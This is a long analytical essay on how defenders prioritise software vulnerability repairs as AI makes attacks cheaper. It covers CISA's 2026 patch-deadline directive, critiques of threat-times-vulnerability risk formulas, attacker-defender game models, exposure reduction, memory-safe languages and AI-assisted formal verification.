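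Suppose an agency runs both programs on servers that anyone on the internet can reach. HFS is exposed and listed in KEV, and an attacker who can run any code has total control. With yes answers to those three questions, the agency has three days and must check for a break-in, whether or not attackers can automate the attack.

TYPO3 is also exposed and listed. Under CERT/CC's definition, a leak gives total control only if it reveals everything on the system, so an ordinary leak gives partial control. If the attack were automatable, TYPO3 would have three yeses and a three-day deadline as well. CISA's 14 days match the table's deadline for an exposed system whose flaw is not automatable.

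A day earlier, before CISA listed the flaws, the agency would have had 60 days to repair TYPO3. For HFS it would have had three days if the attack was automatable and 14 if it was not. An agency's own actions can also change a deadline, and Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the example of taking a system off the internet. This could extend the HFS deadline to 14 days if the attack is not automatable, but it would not extend the TYPO3 deadline, because a listed flaw never gets more than 14 days.

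### When every flaw is automatable

AI affects the automation question most. If attackers could automate every attack, the two left-hand columns of the table would be empty and only eight combinations would remain. Four have a three-day deadline, two have 14 days and two have 60, so no flaw could wait for an upgrade.

CISA had checked the table against the flaws at one large agency. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that about 1 per cent fell in the three-day group and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. The example of an invented agency with 1,000 flaws shows what would happen to these shares. The first and last rows match CISA's percentages, and the other rows are made up.

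| Flaws | Number | Deadline now | Deadline if all are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not listed, not automatable | 600 | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| Not exposed, not listed, automatable | 270 | 60 days | 60 days |
| Exposed, not listed, partial control, not automatable | 50 | 60 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, not listed, partial control, automatable | 20 | 14 days | 14 days |
| Exposed, not listed, total control, not automatable | 30 | 14 days | 3 days |
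| Not exposed, listed, total control, not automatable | 20 | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Already due in three days | 10 | 3 days | 3 days |

The number of repairs due within three days rises from ten to 60, and the number due within 60 days rises from 320 to 870. One question now has the same answer for every flaw, but the other three still sort the flaws into three groups, with only 6 per cent in the most urgent one. A ranking by likelihood alone would no longer distinguish between the flaws.

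The extreme case will probably not fully arrive, because some attacks need physical access or a victim's mistake at the right moment. There is stronger evidence of movement toward it. For example, Shaikh's FORGE system cheaply exploited most of the flaws it tried, although it did not have to find its targets.

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has already adopted something close to the extreme case. It requires providers to assume that attacks on a flaw can be automated unless they have evidence otherwise. FedRAMP (2026) says this goes further than CISA's directive. A provider that cannot patch quickly can instead make other changes so that outsiders can no longer reach the flaw or automate an attack on it.

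FedRAMP's assumption puts the burden of proof in the right place, because wrongly rating a flaw automatable means repairing it too early, while wrongly rating it not automatable may leave an internal flaw open for years.

### How the other answers hold up

A flaw is added to CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list only after attackers have exploited it. None of the OpenEMR flaws was on the list weeks after attacks on them began, so a clinic following the directive's table would still have answered no to the KEV question. It would have had three days to fix any flaw that was automatable and gave an attacker total control, and 14 or 60 days to fix the others.

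Base-rate drift is harder to see in the automation answer, where a 2024 rating reflects what the assessor thought attackers could automate then. Tenable points out that the deadline changes when CISA updates a rating, but somebody has to reassess the old flaw first. Few people are likely to do that while tens of thousands of new flaws arrive every month or two.

Exposure and technical impact describe the defender's system, so neither answer changes when attacks become cheaper. Exposure can still be hard to judge. Tod Beardsley, who once ran the KEV section at CISA, asks in a post for the security company runZero whether a system behind a firewall becomes exposed when someone finds a flaw in the firewall but nobody is known to have exploited it. AI agents may raise similar questions. A machine with no public address might run an agent that reads email from strangers, and the official definition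 does not clearly settle whether that machine is exposed.

Tenable, which sells vulnerability management software, reports that exploited flaws usually give the attacker total control. If so, the question about technical impact does little to separate the flaws on the KEV list from each other, though it may still separate the much larger number not on it.

Agencies can also share errors and deadlines. CISA supplies the answers to three of the questions, so a wrong rating for one flaw gives every agency that relies on it the wrong deadline. When the rating is right, all the affected agencies get the work at the same time. In late October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that hackers were exploiting critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. DiMolfetta's *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website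 security flaws* (2026) reported that the flaws could give attackers control of government web servers without a password, and that every affected agency had the same deadline.

Attackers can also read the table, so someone who gets into a network with a stolen password knows that internal flaws outside the KEV list may remain open until the next upgrade, even if they give total control. An attacker who uses a flaw quietly against a few victims also delays its listing. Like CVSS, the table is weak against attacks that combine flaws, because it rates each flaw separately.

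### Missing ratings

CISA says it publishes KEV status, automation and technical impact for every CVE. Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found that only 45.8 per cent of CVEs had the SSVC ratings, so agencies must judge automation and impact themselves for the rest. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells automated ratings and claims 90 per cent coverage, but his figure is specific and easy to check.

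The missing automation ratings matter more than the missing impact ratings. For a flaw that is neither exposed nor listed, total and partial control lead to the same deadline, so whether the repair can wait for an upgrade depends only on the automation rating. Such flaws are the biggest group at the invented agency. If ratings were missing at random for 54 per cent of its flaws, and it treated each unrated flaw as automatable, about 325 of the 600 deferred repairs would become due within 60 days. Treating unrated flaws as not automatable would avoid this work, but it would defer repairs for about 146 of the 270 internal flaws that attackers can automate.

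### Can agencies repair a flaw in three days?

Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said that CISA chose a three-day deadline instead of 24 hours because agencies would be able to meet it, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. Beardsley wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could do so. Recent performance supports his doubt. CyberScoop reports that the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations fully repaired only 26 per cent of the flaws on the KEV list in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median time to a full repair was 43 days.

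Those figures cover many kinds of organisation, so federal agencies may do better. But the directive adds work to the most urgent repairs. According to Inside Privacy's summary of CISA's guidance, agencies should decide within two hours of a listing whether they need to look for a break-in. They should collect evidence and patch within a day, start analysing the evidence on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third.

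Three-day deadlines have also become common for newly listed flaws. When CISA issued the directive, only 31 flaws on the KEV list had one, and Beardsley expected the number to "skyrocket". On 0dayNews' list, seven of the nine flaws that CISA added between 27 November and 4 December had a three-day deadline. This is consistent with the 1 per cent at the large agency, because very few of an agency's flaws are ever on the KEV list. Each new listing can still require an urgent search of every system the agency runs.

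There are no compliance results for the full table yet. Agencies had until August to update their procedures and must meet the deadlines starting 7 December 2026. FedRAMP's rules become mandatory for cloud providers on the same day, because FedRAMP brought the date forward from June 2027 in response to the directive. Providers that need longer can keep their certification under a correction plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

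FedRAMP can therefore punish a provider that ignores the rules. CISA has had less power over agencies. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 directive made agencies report their progress but did not penalise them for missing a deadline. The first useful figure would be the share of three-day repairs that agencies finish on time, counted separately for flaws on and off the KEV list. Agencies have years of practice with listed flaws, so the figure for unlisted ones would better show whether they can act on a warning before an attack.

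### What a yes or no leaves out

A yes-or-no rule is easier to check than a probability. An auditor can find out whether a server is on the internet, but not whether a 7 per cent chance of attack was correct. The rule also leads directly to a deadline. When an answer stops being useful, its columns in the decision table empty, so the change is obvious, whereas an out-of-date probability looks the same as a current one.

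Yes-or-no rules give very different flaws the same treatment. For example, CVE-2025-68613 reached a high EPSS score weeks before it joined the KEV list. Until then its KEV answer was no, the same as for a flaw that no attacker would ever exploit. Unless its other answers happened to be yes, its treatment under the directive would not have reflected the strong warning from its EPSS score.

The directive also leaves out part of severity. CISA's 2022 tree included the importance of the system and the effect on the public, but the 2026 table measures severity only by whether the attacker gets total control. A server that pays disability benefits and one that shows the canteen menu get the same deadline if their other answers match. The deadlines are upper limits, so agencies may repair the benefits server sooner, but the table doesn't require it. Netzer advises agencies to add the system's importance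 themselves.

Yes-or-no answers can also hide disagreement. CERT/CC's definition of automation depends on what attackers can do "reliably", a word two careful people could read differently. Suppose two assessors each judge automation correctly 90 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently. They would disagree about 18 per cent of flaws. At the invented agency, about 157 of the 870 internal, unlisted flaws would then get a 60-day deadline from only one assessor. A probability of 50 per cent would at least have shown the uncertainty. VulnCheck publishes its own ratings next to CISA's, so agencies can look for flaws the two rate differently and review those first.

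Finally, an agency can't calculate an expected loss from the table's deadlines, so it can't use the table to decide whether to hire more staff or whether replacing an old system would be cheaper than patching it for another five years. Those decisions need some estimate of how often attacks will happen and what they will cost.

Agencies can use the two methods together. If every flaw at the invented agency became automatable, 870 of them would share a 60-day deadline, and the table would not show which to fix first. EPSS could set the order for as long as its ranking stayed accurate, and a mistake in the ranking would delay a repair by weeks instead of leaving the flaw open until the next upgrade.

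## Choosing defences against the attacker's best reply

CISA publishes its repair deadlines and FIRST publishes its EPSS scores, so attackers can look up which flaws defenders are likely to fix last. A defender can work out how an attacker would respond to each possible defence, then choose the one that leads to the least harm. Much of the research on this method concerns terrorists and protecting power lines, borders and airports, but the reasoning applies to any attacker who can watch and react.

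### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security analysts often write the risk to a target as

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Many methods of assessing security risk multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence, according to *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* (McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy, 2007). Threat is the probability that somebody attacks, vulnerability is the probability that an attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm a successful attack does. Threat and vulnerability together make up the likelihood term.

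Suppose a defender has two targets and can afford one defence, which would cut the vulnerability of either target from 0.5 to 0.1.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Vulnerability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Consequence | 100 | 150 |
| Risk | 40 | 15 |

With no defence, the risks add up to 55. If the threats stay the same, protecting A reduces the total to 23 (8 for A and 15 for B), and protecting B reduces it to 43 (40 and 3). A defender who trusts the formula therefore protects A.

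But suppose the attacker sees which target is protected and then attacks the one where the expected harm is greatest. If the defender protects A, the expected harm is 10 units from an attack on A and 75 from an attack on B, so the attacker chooses B. If the defender protects B, the figures are 50 for A and 15 for B, so the attacker chooses A. Protecting B is better because it limits the expected harm to 50. Protecting A achieves nothing, since this attacker would have attacked B anyway, with the same expected harm of 75.

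The National Research Council warned that analysts overstate what a defence achieves if they ignore attackers' ability to switch targets, and understate it if they ignore deterrence. The formula makes the first error when it gives a reduction of 32 for defending A. It makes the second if this attacker would ignore anything worth less than 60, because protecting B would then prevent the attack altogether, but the formula gives a reduction of only 12.

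The threat estimate of 0.8 for A may have been accurate while B was much harder to attack. If AI made both easy to attack, the attacker would prefer B and the base rates would drift, but the defender's records would still show attacks on A.

*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) identifies other faults in the formula, using examples from a method that DHS used to protect important sites. The formula leaves out correlations between its terms, its risks cannot simply be added together, and its scores do not tell a defender how to divide a budget.

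Correlation between threat and vulnerability can alone make a large difference. Suppose a site is short of guards on half of all days, and an attack would succeed 90 per cent of the time on those days and 10 per cent on the others. The average vulnerability is 0.5. If the threat is also 0.5, the formula gives a 25 per cent chance of a successful attack. An attacker who waits for a day with few guards raises that chance to 45 per cent. Using 0.9 for vulnerability would correct the formula, but a defender would think to do so only if they knew the attacker was waiting.

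### What the attacker finds out first

Cox developed the argument with Gerald Brown of the US Naval Postgraduate School in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They imagined experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The middle attack then becomes the most likely. A less confident attacker might instead copy whichever attack the experts think will work best. Any ranking, even a random one, would then make its own top entry the most likely attack.

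Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30 per cent chance of success and attack B a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack of either kind would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success and, without further information, would choose B, so the defender seems to need a heavy defence against B.

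Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40 per cent chance that it would not, in which case the attacker tries A. Brown and Cox calculated that defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending lightly against both attacks saves 576,000. The table applies the same reasoning to three cases that differ in what the attacker knows. In the last row, Brown and Cox assume that the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work.

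| What the attacker can find out first | Expected deaths with a heavy defence against B | Expected deaths with light defences against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The threat for A is 0, 0.4 or 0.3 from the top row to the bottom, so a defender who does not know which row applies cannot settle on one value. Brown and Cox recommended robust optimisation, in which the defender lists all the probabilities consistent with what they know and chooses the defence whose worst result is least bad. Here that is the light defence, which leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 for the alternative. AI agents that test systems cheaply make the lower rows more likely, because attackers no longer need to guess which attack will work.

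Records of past attacks can also mislead when attackers differ in skill. Brown and Cox made up this record of two types of attack.

| | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks four times as likely to succeed in the last row only because elite attackers have mostly used it. A defender who saw only that row would defend against type A. If that defence drove elite attackers to type B, about 909 of their 1,000 attacks would succeed instead of 500.

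### Working out the reply

Cox's alternative is two-level optimisation, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, give a version in which the defender solves

min over x of { max over y of Σₖ (cₖ + pₖxₖ) yₖ }

Here xₖ is 1 if the defender protects target k, yₖ is 1 if the attacker attacks it, and each is otherwise 0. An unprotected target is worth cₖ to the attacker, and protection changes that value by pₖ, which is zero or negative. The attacker chooses y to maximise the sum, and the defender chooses x to minimise that maximum. Limited resources restrict both sides' choices.

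Target A has c = 50 and p = −40, and target B has c = 75 and p = −60. The maximum is 75 if the defender protects A and 50 if it protects B, so the defender protects B.

Brown and colleagues illustrate the formula with a city that has fewer security teams than subway stations and expects several attacks at once. If guarding a station makes it completely safe, the solution is simply to guard the most valuable stations, which means ranking them by severity alone.

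Rankings work less well when the targets depend on each other. A town with money for one bomb-disposal truck would put it in the centre, but a town with two trucks might put both somewhere else. When the best pair of locations leaves out the best single location, no ranked list can give both answers.

Power grids have the same problem, because after an attack the operator sends electricity along other lines. Brown and colleagues therefore add a third level:

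min over defences { max over attacks { min over ways of running the grid: cost } }

They tried this on a test grid with 69 power lines, where the attacker could destroy four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour. The best defence reduced the cost to $421,028, although it covered only two of the four lines in that attack. The cost would be almost 28 per cent higher, at $538,192, if a planner took the more natural course of protecting all four first and then placing the other four defences as well as possible, because the attacker would switch to different lines.

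### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

In these models the attacker sees every defence, but hiding some of them can help a great deal. Brown and colleagues modelled smugglers' routes across the border near Yuma, Arizona, and estimated a 4 per cent chance of detecting an infiltrator with no improvements. Visible checkpoints, patrols, sensors and a helicopter raised it to 11 per cent, while one hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60 per cent. They trusted the comparison more than the figures, and they expected infiltrators to discover the trick eventually.

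Moving a defence at random protects for longer than keeping a fixed location secret. Suppose the defender protects target B on 65 per cent of days and target A on the rest, in no predictable order. An attack on A does 50 units of harm when the defence is at B and 10 when it is at A, an average of 36. An attack on B does 15 units when B is defended and 75 when it is not, which also averages 36. An attacker who knows the odds can still do no better than 36 on average, compared with 50 when the defence always stays at B.

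Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used this idea since August 2007. Pita and Jain (2009), in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, describe a program called ARMOR, which randomises checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals. It solves a game in which the police commit to a set of odds and the attacker responds, and it allows for several types of attacker. Officers can override its schedules. The idea only suits defences that can be moved, so it would help with dog patrols or spot checks of computer logs but not with a software patch.

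### Setting the chance of attack to one

A simpler approach is to assume that an attack will happen and ask how much harm it would do. This conditional risk is vulnerability × consequence. It is 50 for A and 75 for B, so a defender who ranks targets this way protects B without solving a game.

McGill and colleagues begin their method this way. They list every plausible type of attack on a site, whether or not there is intelligence that anyone is planning it, and assess the loss and the attacker's chance of success. Only then do they add a likelihood, based on how attractive each attack is compared with the others. For an intruder who has to cross two security zones, the chance that guards reach the intruder in time is

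D₁E₁ + (1 − D₁)D₂E₂

where D is the chance of detection in each zone and E is the chance that guards then arrive in time.

Suppose cameras in a depot's yard detect half of all intruders and the guards reach 90 per cent of those in time. An alarm inside the building detects 80 per cent of the intruders the cameras missed, but the guards reach only half of those. The guards therefore intercept 65 per cent of intruders. If they win four fights out of five, they stop 52 per cent. If nine in ten of the rest succeed, an attack has a 43 per cent chance of success. If a successful attack would do £200 million of damage, the conditional risk is £86 million. Better cameras that detected 90 per cent of intruders would cut this risk to £58 million. The owner can check most of these figures in drills, without knowing who might attack.

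Conditional risk, which sets the chance of attack to one, becomes more accurate as attacks get cheaper. If an attacker has the resources to attack both A and B, the defender no longer has to predict which one they will choose, and setting the chance to one introduces no error. The expected harm is then the sum of the conditional risks, which is 85 if the defender protects A and 65 if the defender protects B.

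Nuclear regulators use a related method called the design basis threat. The regulator describes an adversary, for example six trained attackers with a truck bomb and one employee's help, and each plant has to show it could defeat them. Nobody estimates how often such a group would attack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) traces its design basis threat for sabotage to 1979. It has so far interpreted its rules to mean that a plant cannot count on help from the police, so the plant's own guards must be able to defeat the attackers.

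### The case for keeping probabilities

Some analysts think the critics have rejected a useful tool because people use it badly. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They argued that any probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether the threat is a terrorist or a storm. DHS had defended its bioterrorism model on similar grounds. In a letter answering Brown and Cox, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that small invented examples do not prove that the alternatives would work on real problems.

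People who defend the use of probability are right in principle, as the two targets show. Let s be the probability that the attacker makes the best reply, and assume that otherwise the old threats of 0.8 and 0.2 still apply. Protecting A leaves an expected harm of 75s + 23(1 − s), and protecting B leaves 50s + 43(1 − s). The two are equal when s is about 0.44. A defender who thinks s is lower should protect A, and one who thinks it is higher should protect B. The mistake was to treat the threat as fixed, which sets s to zero. Cheap attacks raise s, because an attacker who can switch methods for a few dollars has little reason to keep to the old target.

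Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot account for information that only the attackers have. In the record of elite and ordinary attackers, for example, a defender who saw only the totals would have no reason to suspect that type B was easier. They also argued that one counterexample, however small, is enough to disprove a general claim.

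Their other argument concerned experts' track record. They cited an evaluation of a US military project to forecast political crises, which had aimed for 80 per cent accuracy. Simple models based on recent events came close to that target, because most places that are peaceful this month are peaceful next month. But such models miss every outbreak and every end of a conflict. Threat estimates based on past attacks similarly miss new kinds of attack that start when costs fall.

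Brown and Cox are convincing about the formula with fixed inputs, but not when they say that better risk analysis is "easy". In 2006, Brown and colleagues could not yet solve their three-level model for a full-size power grid, and in 2010 the National Research Council found that full game-theoretic methods were not ready for problems of realistic complexity. The Council also thought that terrorists were harder to model than armies, whose tactics usually follow written doctrine. Criminals are probably harder to model than armies too.

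### Which attacker to plan for

Modelling the attacker's reply requires knowing what the attacker wants. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014), in *Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures*, describe models in which the defender moves first as tools for planning against "a known adversary", but defenders rarely know theirs. Suppose the attacker has a grudge against A and will attack it whatever the defender does. Protecting A would limit the harm to 10, while protecting B, the choice that minimises the worst-case harm, leaves it at 50. Protecting B does, however, guarantee that the harm will not exceed 50, whichever target the attacker prefers.

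The guarantee depends on how much the attacker can do, and estimating that brings back a judgement of likelihood. Brown and colleagues doubt that terrorists could strike more than ten electricity substations in a region at once, and suggest ten as a cautious limit. This treats an attack on eleven as too unlikely to plan for. That may be sound for people carrying explosives, but in attacks on computers, the number of targets an attacker can reach at once is what AI agents change most.

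A regulator makes the same kind of judgement when it specifies an adversary, since a plant that can defeat six attackers may lose to 20. The specification also changes over time. Congress directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its specification, and the Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) proposed writing into its general rules the tougher requirements it had imposed by order in April 2003. The Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes allowing some stores of spent fuel away from reactors to have security suited to their "risk profile". Each revision involves deciding which attackers are worth preparing for. RAND's tiers of attacker also go out of date, because what an amateur can do with $1,000 has changed since 2024.

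Worst-case planning can show where to put a defence, but it also gives no reason to stop spending, because setting the chance of attack to one makes almost any defence look worth buying. Suppose the units of harm are millions of pounds and the defence of B costs £10 million. If an attack is certain, the defence saves £25 million by cutting the worst loss from £75 million to £50 million. But if attacks come once a century and the defence lasts 20 years, it saves £5 million on average, half its cost.

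Brown and colleagues suggest solving the model for a range of attackers' resources and looking for defences that work well across that range. They tried this on the Louisiana section of the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil store. With no defences, destroying the two storage sites stopped all deliveries. With a core of pipelines and pumps protected, an attacker had to destroy at least seven other components to halve the maximum output. Securing everything within ten miles of each storage site preserved three-quarters of the capacity against any number of attacks.

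## Reducing exposure and damage instead of ranking threats

Predicting how an attacker will respond helps a defender decide what to protect first. How much that decision matters depends on how much the defender can repair.

Suppose a company's scanners report 4,000 findings a month and its staff fix 1,500. The backlog grows by 2,500 a month and reaches 30,000 in a year. Staff will never fix five findings in eight, so the ranking determines which flaws stay open for good. If they could fix 4,500 a month, they would eventually fix them all, and the ranking would only set the order. The order would still matter for years, because clearing the 30,000 at a net 500 a month would take five years.

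The company can fix flaws faster, expose fewer of them to attackers, or limit the damage from a successful attack. It can do any of these without predicting which flaws attackers will choose.

### How quickly organisations patch

Real backlogs are growing too. Security Point Break (2026) cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, which counted 527 million vulnerability instances, up from 296 million a year earlier. Organisations proactively fixed 63.7 million in 2025, about 30 per cent more than the year before. But the total grew by 78 per cent, so the share they fixed fell from about 17 to 12 per cent. Part of the growth may be due to Verizon's data covering more machines.

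The median time to fully repair a flaw on the KEV list also rose, from 32 days to 43 days a year later. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares this to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, because the number of findings is growing while repair is not getting faster. It blames the backlog for the closure of two programmes that accepted reports of flaws, one run by curl and one by the company HackerOne.

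AI has helped software makers more visibly than their customers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox while testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop. That was more than ten times the number it found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. The figure doesn't show how much of the fixing the AI did, but Mozilla's engineers evidently kept up with the vulnerabilities the AI found.

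Customers then have to install the patch. Firefox can update itself, but a hospital may have to test a patch and find a time to restart a machine that patients depend on. Verizon's 43-day figure is for this second step and comes from 2025, before Mythos Preview existed.

Writing patches faster can even hurt customers who are slow to install them. In an emergency briefing in April, the training organisation SANS Institute (2026) and its partners warned that every patch is also a blueprint for an exploit, because AI can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. If a maker publishes ten times as many patches and a customer still takes 43 days to install them, attackers can learn of ten times as many flaws to use against that customer.

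Estimates differ on how much faster customers need to patch. The SANS briefing quotes a mean of less than one day from disclosure to confirmed exploitation in 2026, while VulnCheck's median for the first half of the year was 80 days. The two figures must cover different flaws. A firm that cut its patching time from 43 days to 14 would be in time for most exploited flaws if VulnCheck's figure is the better guide, but still too late for many if the one SANS quotes is.

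Some companies have stopped relying on faster patching alone. In *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), Jason Lewkowicz of the consulting firm Accenture says that about 80 per cent of client conversations after Anthropic's April announcement were about patching faster, but that by October about 80 per cent were about rethinking the whole approach. Accenture sells that kind of advice, so the percentages are not neutral evidence.

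### Taking systems off the internet

In May 2026 the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a wave of patches that would fix decades of neglected problems (*Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, 2026). It advised them to switch on automatic updates, even for devices with built-in software, which removes the need to rank those patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* lists SSVC, the decision-tree method, only as a fallback for organisations that cannot use the simpler options.

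The agency's December advice, published after AISI's Zero Energy result, begins with reducing exposure. As KBY Technologies summarises it, organisations should remove internet access from anything that does not need it and move many of the remaining systems behind a login service or a corporate VPN (an encrypted connection for staff). They should patch whatever is still exposed "within hours (rather than days)". If an exposed system is too old to scan, patch or monitor, they should plan to replace or remove it, and until then assume an attacker may already be inside.

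Reducing exposure works without a forecast of attacks, as an invented example shows. A firm has 40 services on the internet, and on any given day each has a 5 per cent chance of containing a hole that an AI agent could use. If these chances are independent, the firm has an 87 per cent chance of at least one way in (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). With only ten services online, the chance falls to 40 per cent. To match that with all 40 online, the firm would have to cut each service's chance from 5 to 1.3 per cent, which might mean patching about four times as fast.

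Moving the other 30 services behind a VPN exposes the VPN itself, which raises the chance that an attacker has a way in from 40 to 43 per cent. Breaking into the VPN could also do more damage than breaking into another exposed device, since the attacker may reach all 30 services behind it. Investigators repeatedly linked ransomware to VPN flaws in 2025, according to Security Point Break. But a firm that cannot patch 40 services within hours may be able to patch one VPN that quickly.

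Devices at the edge of a network, such as VPN servers, firewalls and routers, become especially dangerous when their makers stop issuing patches. CISA therefore requires US civilian agencies to remove unsupported edge devices. The NCSC has given similar advice and, according to The Record, warned that some old technology may no longer be viable if its owners cannot secure it.

CircleID's *UK Warns of Rising Cyberattacks on Exposed Industrial Systems* reports that attackers increasingly target internet-exposed industrial systems, routers and other edge devices, and that some of these intrusions have disrupted real-world services. Removing this exposure plausibly prevents break-ins, though the report doesn't measure how many.

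Reducing exposure and damage mostly takes staff time and new equipment. Someone has to list every reachable service and find out who uses it, and staff may lose convenient access from home. Replacing an old factory controller can cost far more than patching it. The firm still has to choose which systems to move first, but it can base that choice on who needs each service, which its own staff can tell it.

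Reducing exposure does not stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password or sends an employee a convincing email. The NCSC therefore also recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a secret stored on a person's device. NCSC New Zealand also advises reducing exposure, but tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in anyway.

### Ruling out a kind of flaw

Programs with fewer flaws need fewer repairs. Many flaws are memory errors. Suppose a program sets aside 100 bytes for a customer's name and an attacker sends 300. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the extra 200 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the name, and a skilled attacker can use this to take control of the program.

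In older languages such as C, the programmer has to get all these checks right. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Go, do the checks automatically or reject the faulty program before it runs. A firm that writes new code in one of these languages does not need to estimate how likely attackers are to find an overflow in it. The main drawback is having to rewrite old code. The languages also do not prevent other mistakes, such as showing one patient's records to another, and programmers can switch off some of the protection.

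Formal verification goes further by proving that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Testing cannot do this, because even a program that reads only eight bytes has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need 585 years to try them all. A proof covers all of them at once, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step.

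Proving software correct used to take an enormous amount of work. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a program with 200,000 lines of code would take about 460 person-years. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI suits this work because its mistakes do little harm. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the AI tries again.

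Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) supports that argument. Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. The proofs concern the compiled code, the instructions a chip runs, so they also cover errors introduced in translating the programmer's text into those instructions. Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it had to patch some of them before it could complete a proof.

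The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds large numbers of unusual inputs to open-source software to find crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the small test programs that feed in these inputs, about two per library. Each proof shows that, for any input under 64 MB, its test program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

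That is a much stronger guarantee than a test, but it has several limits:

- A library may contain functions that the test programs never use.
- The proofs assume a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a chip design that few office computers use. They do not automatically apply to a copy compiled for another chip.
- The test programs do one thing at a time, so the proofs do not cover errors that arise when parts of a program run at once.
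- A program can finish normally and still do the wrong thing, such as accepting a forged signature.

The software a proof depends on can also have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes tests of a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, that had been verified in the language Lean. The tests found a memory error in the supporting code that runs Lean programs.

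An attack that cannot succeed earns the attacker nothing, even if it is free. The verification company Galois therefore argues in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that defenders could prove that flaws are absent instead of racing to patch them. Galois would profit from that change, and its conclusion is premature for most software. Someone still has to state which properties matter, and a mistake there produces a valid proof of the wrong thing.

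Defenders also have to choose which code to verify first. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests starting with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and planning how to get people to adopt the verified versions. For larger programs, or when defenders need results sooner, it recommends other measures. It is easier to find out how widely a program is used than which attackers will target it. Verifying widely used programs also protects against some correlated attacks, since one proof covers every user who installs the verified copy.

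### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Energy, spent years closing vulnerabilities in energy systems and concluded that nobody could patch them all. Its alternative is consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering (CCE). Oberhaus (2025) explains in *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* that CCE starts from the assumption that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. The aim is to stop the intruder from causing a disaster.

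In the first of the four phases, a team assumes that the attacker has every password, can enter the building, understands the equipment and has the necessary money and expertise. Planning against a chosen adversary also fixes the attacker in advance. The team lists events that would stop the organisation doing its essential work and drops those that no computer attack could cause. It then scores each remaining event 0, 1, 3 or 5 on several criteria and weights the scores.

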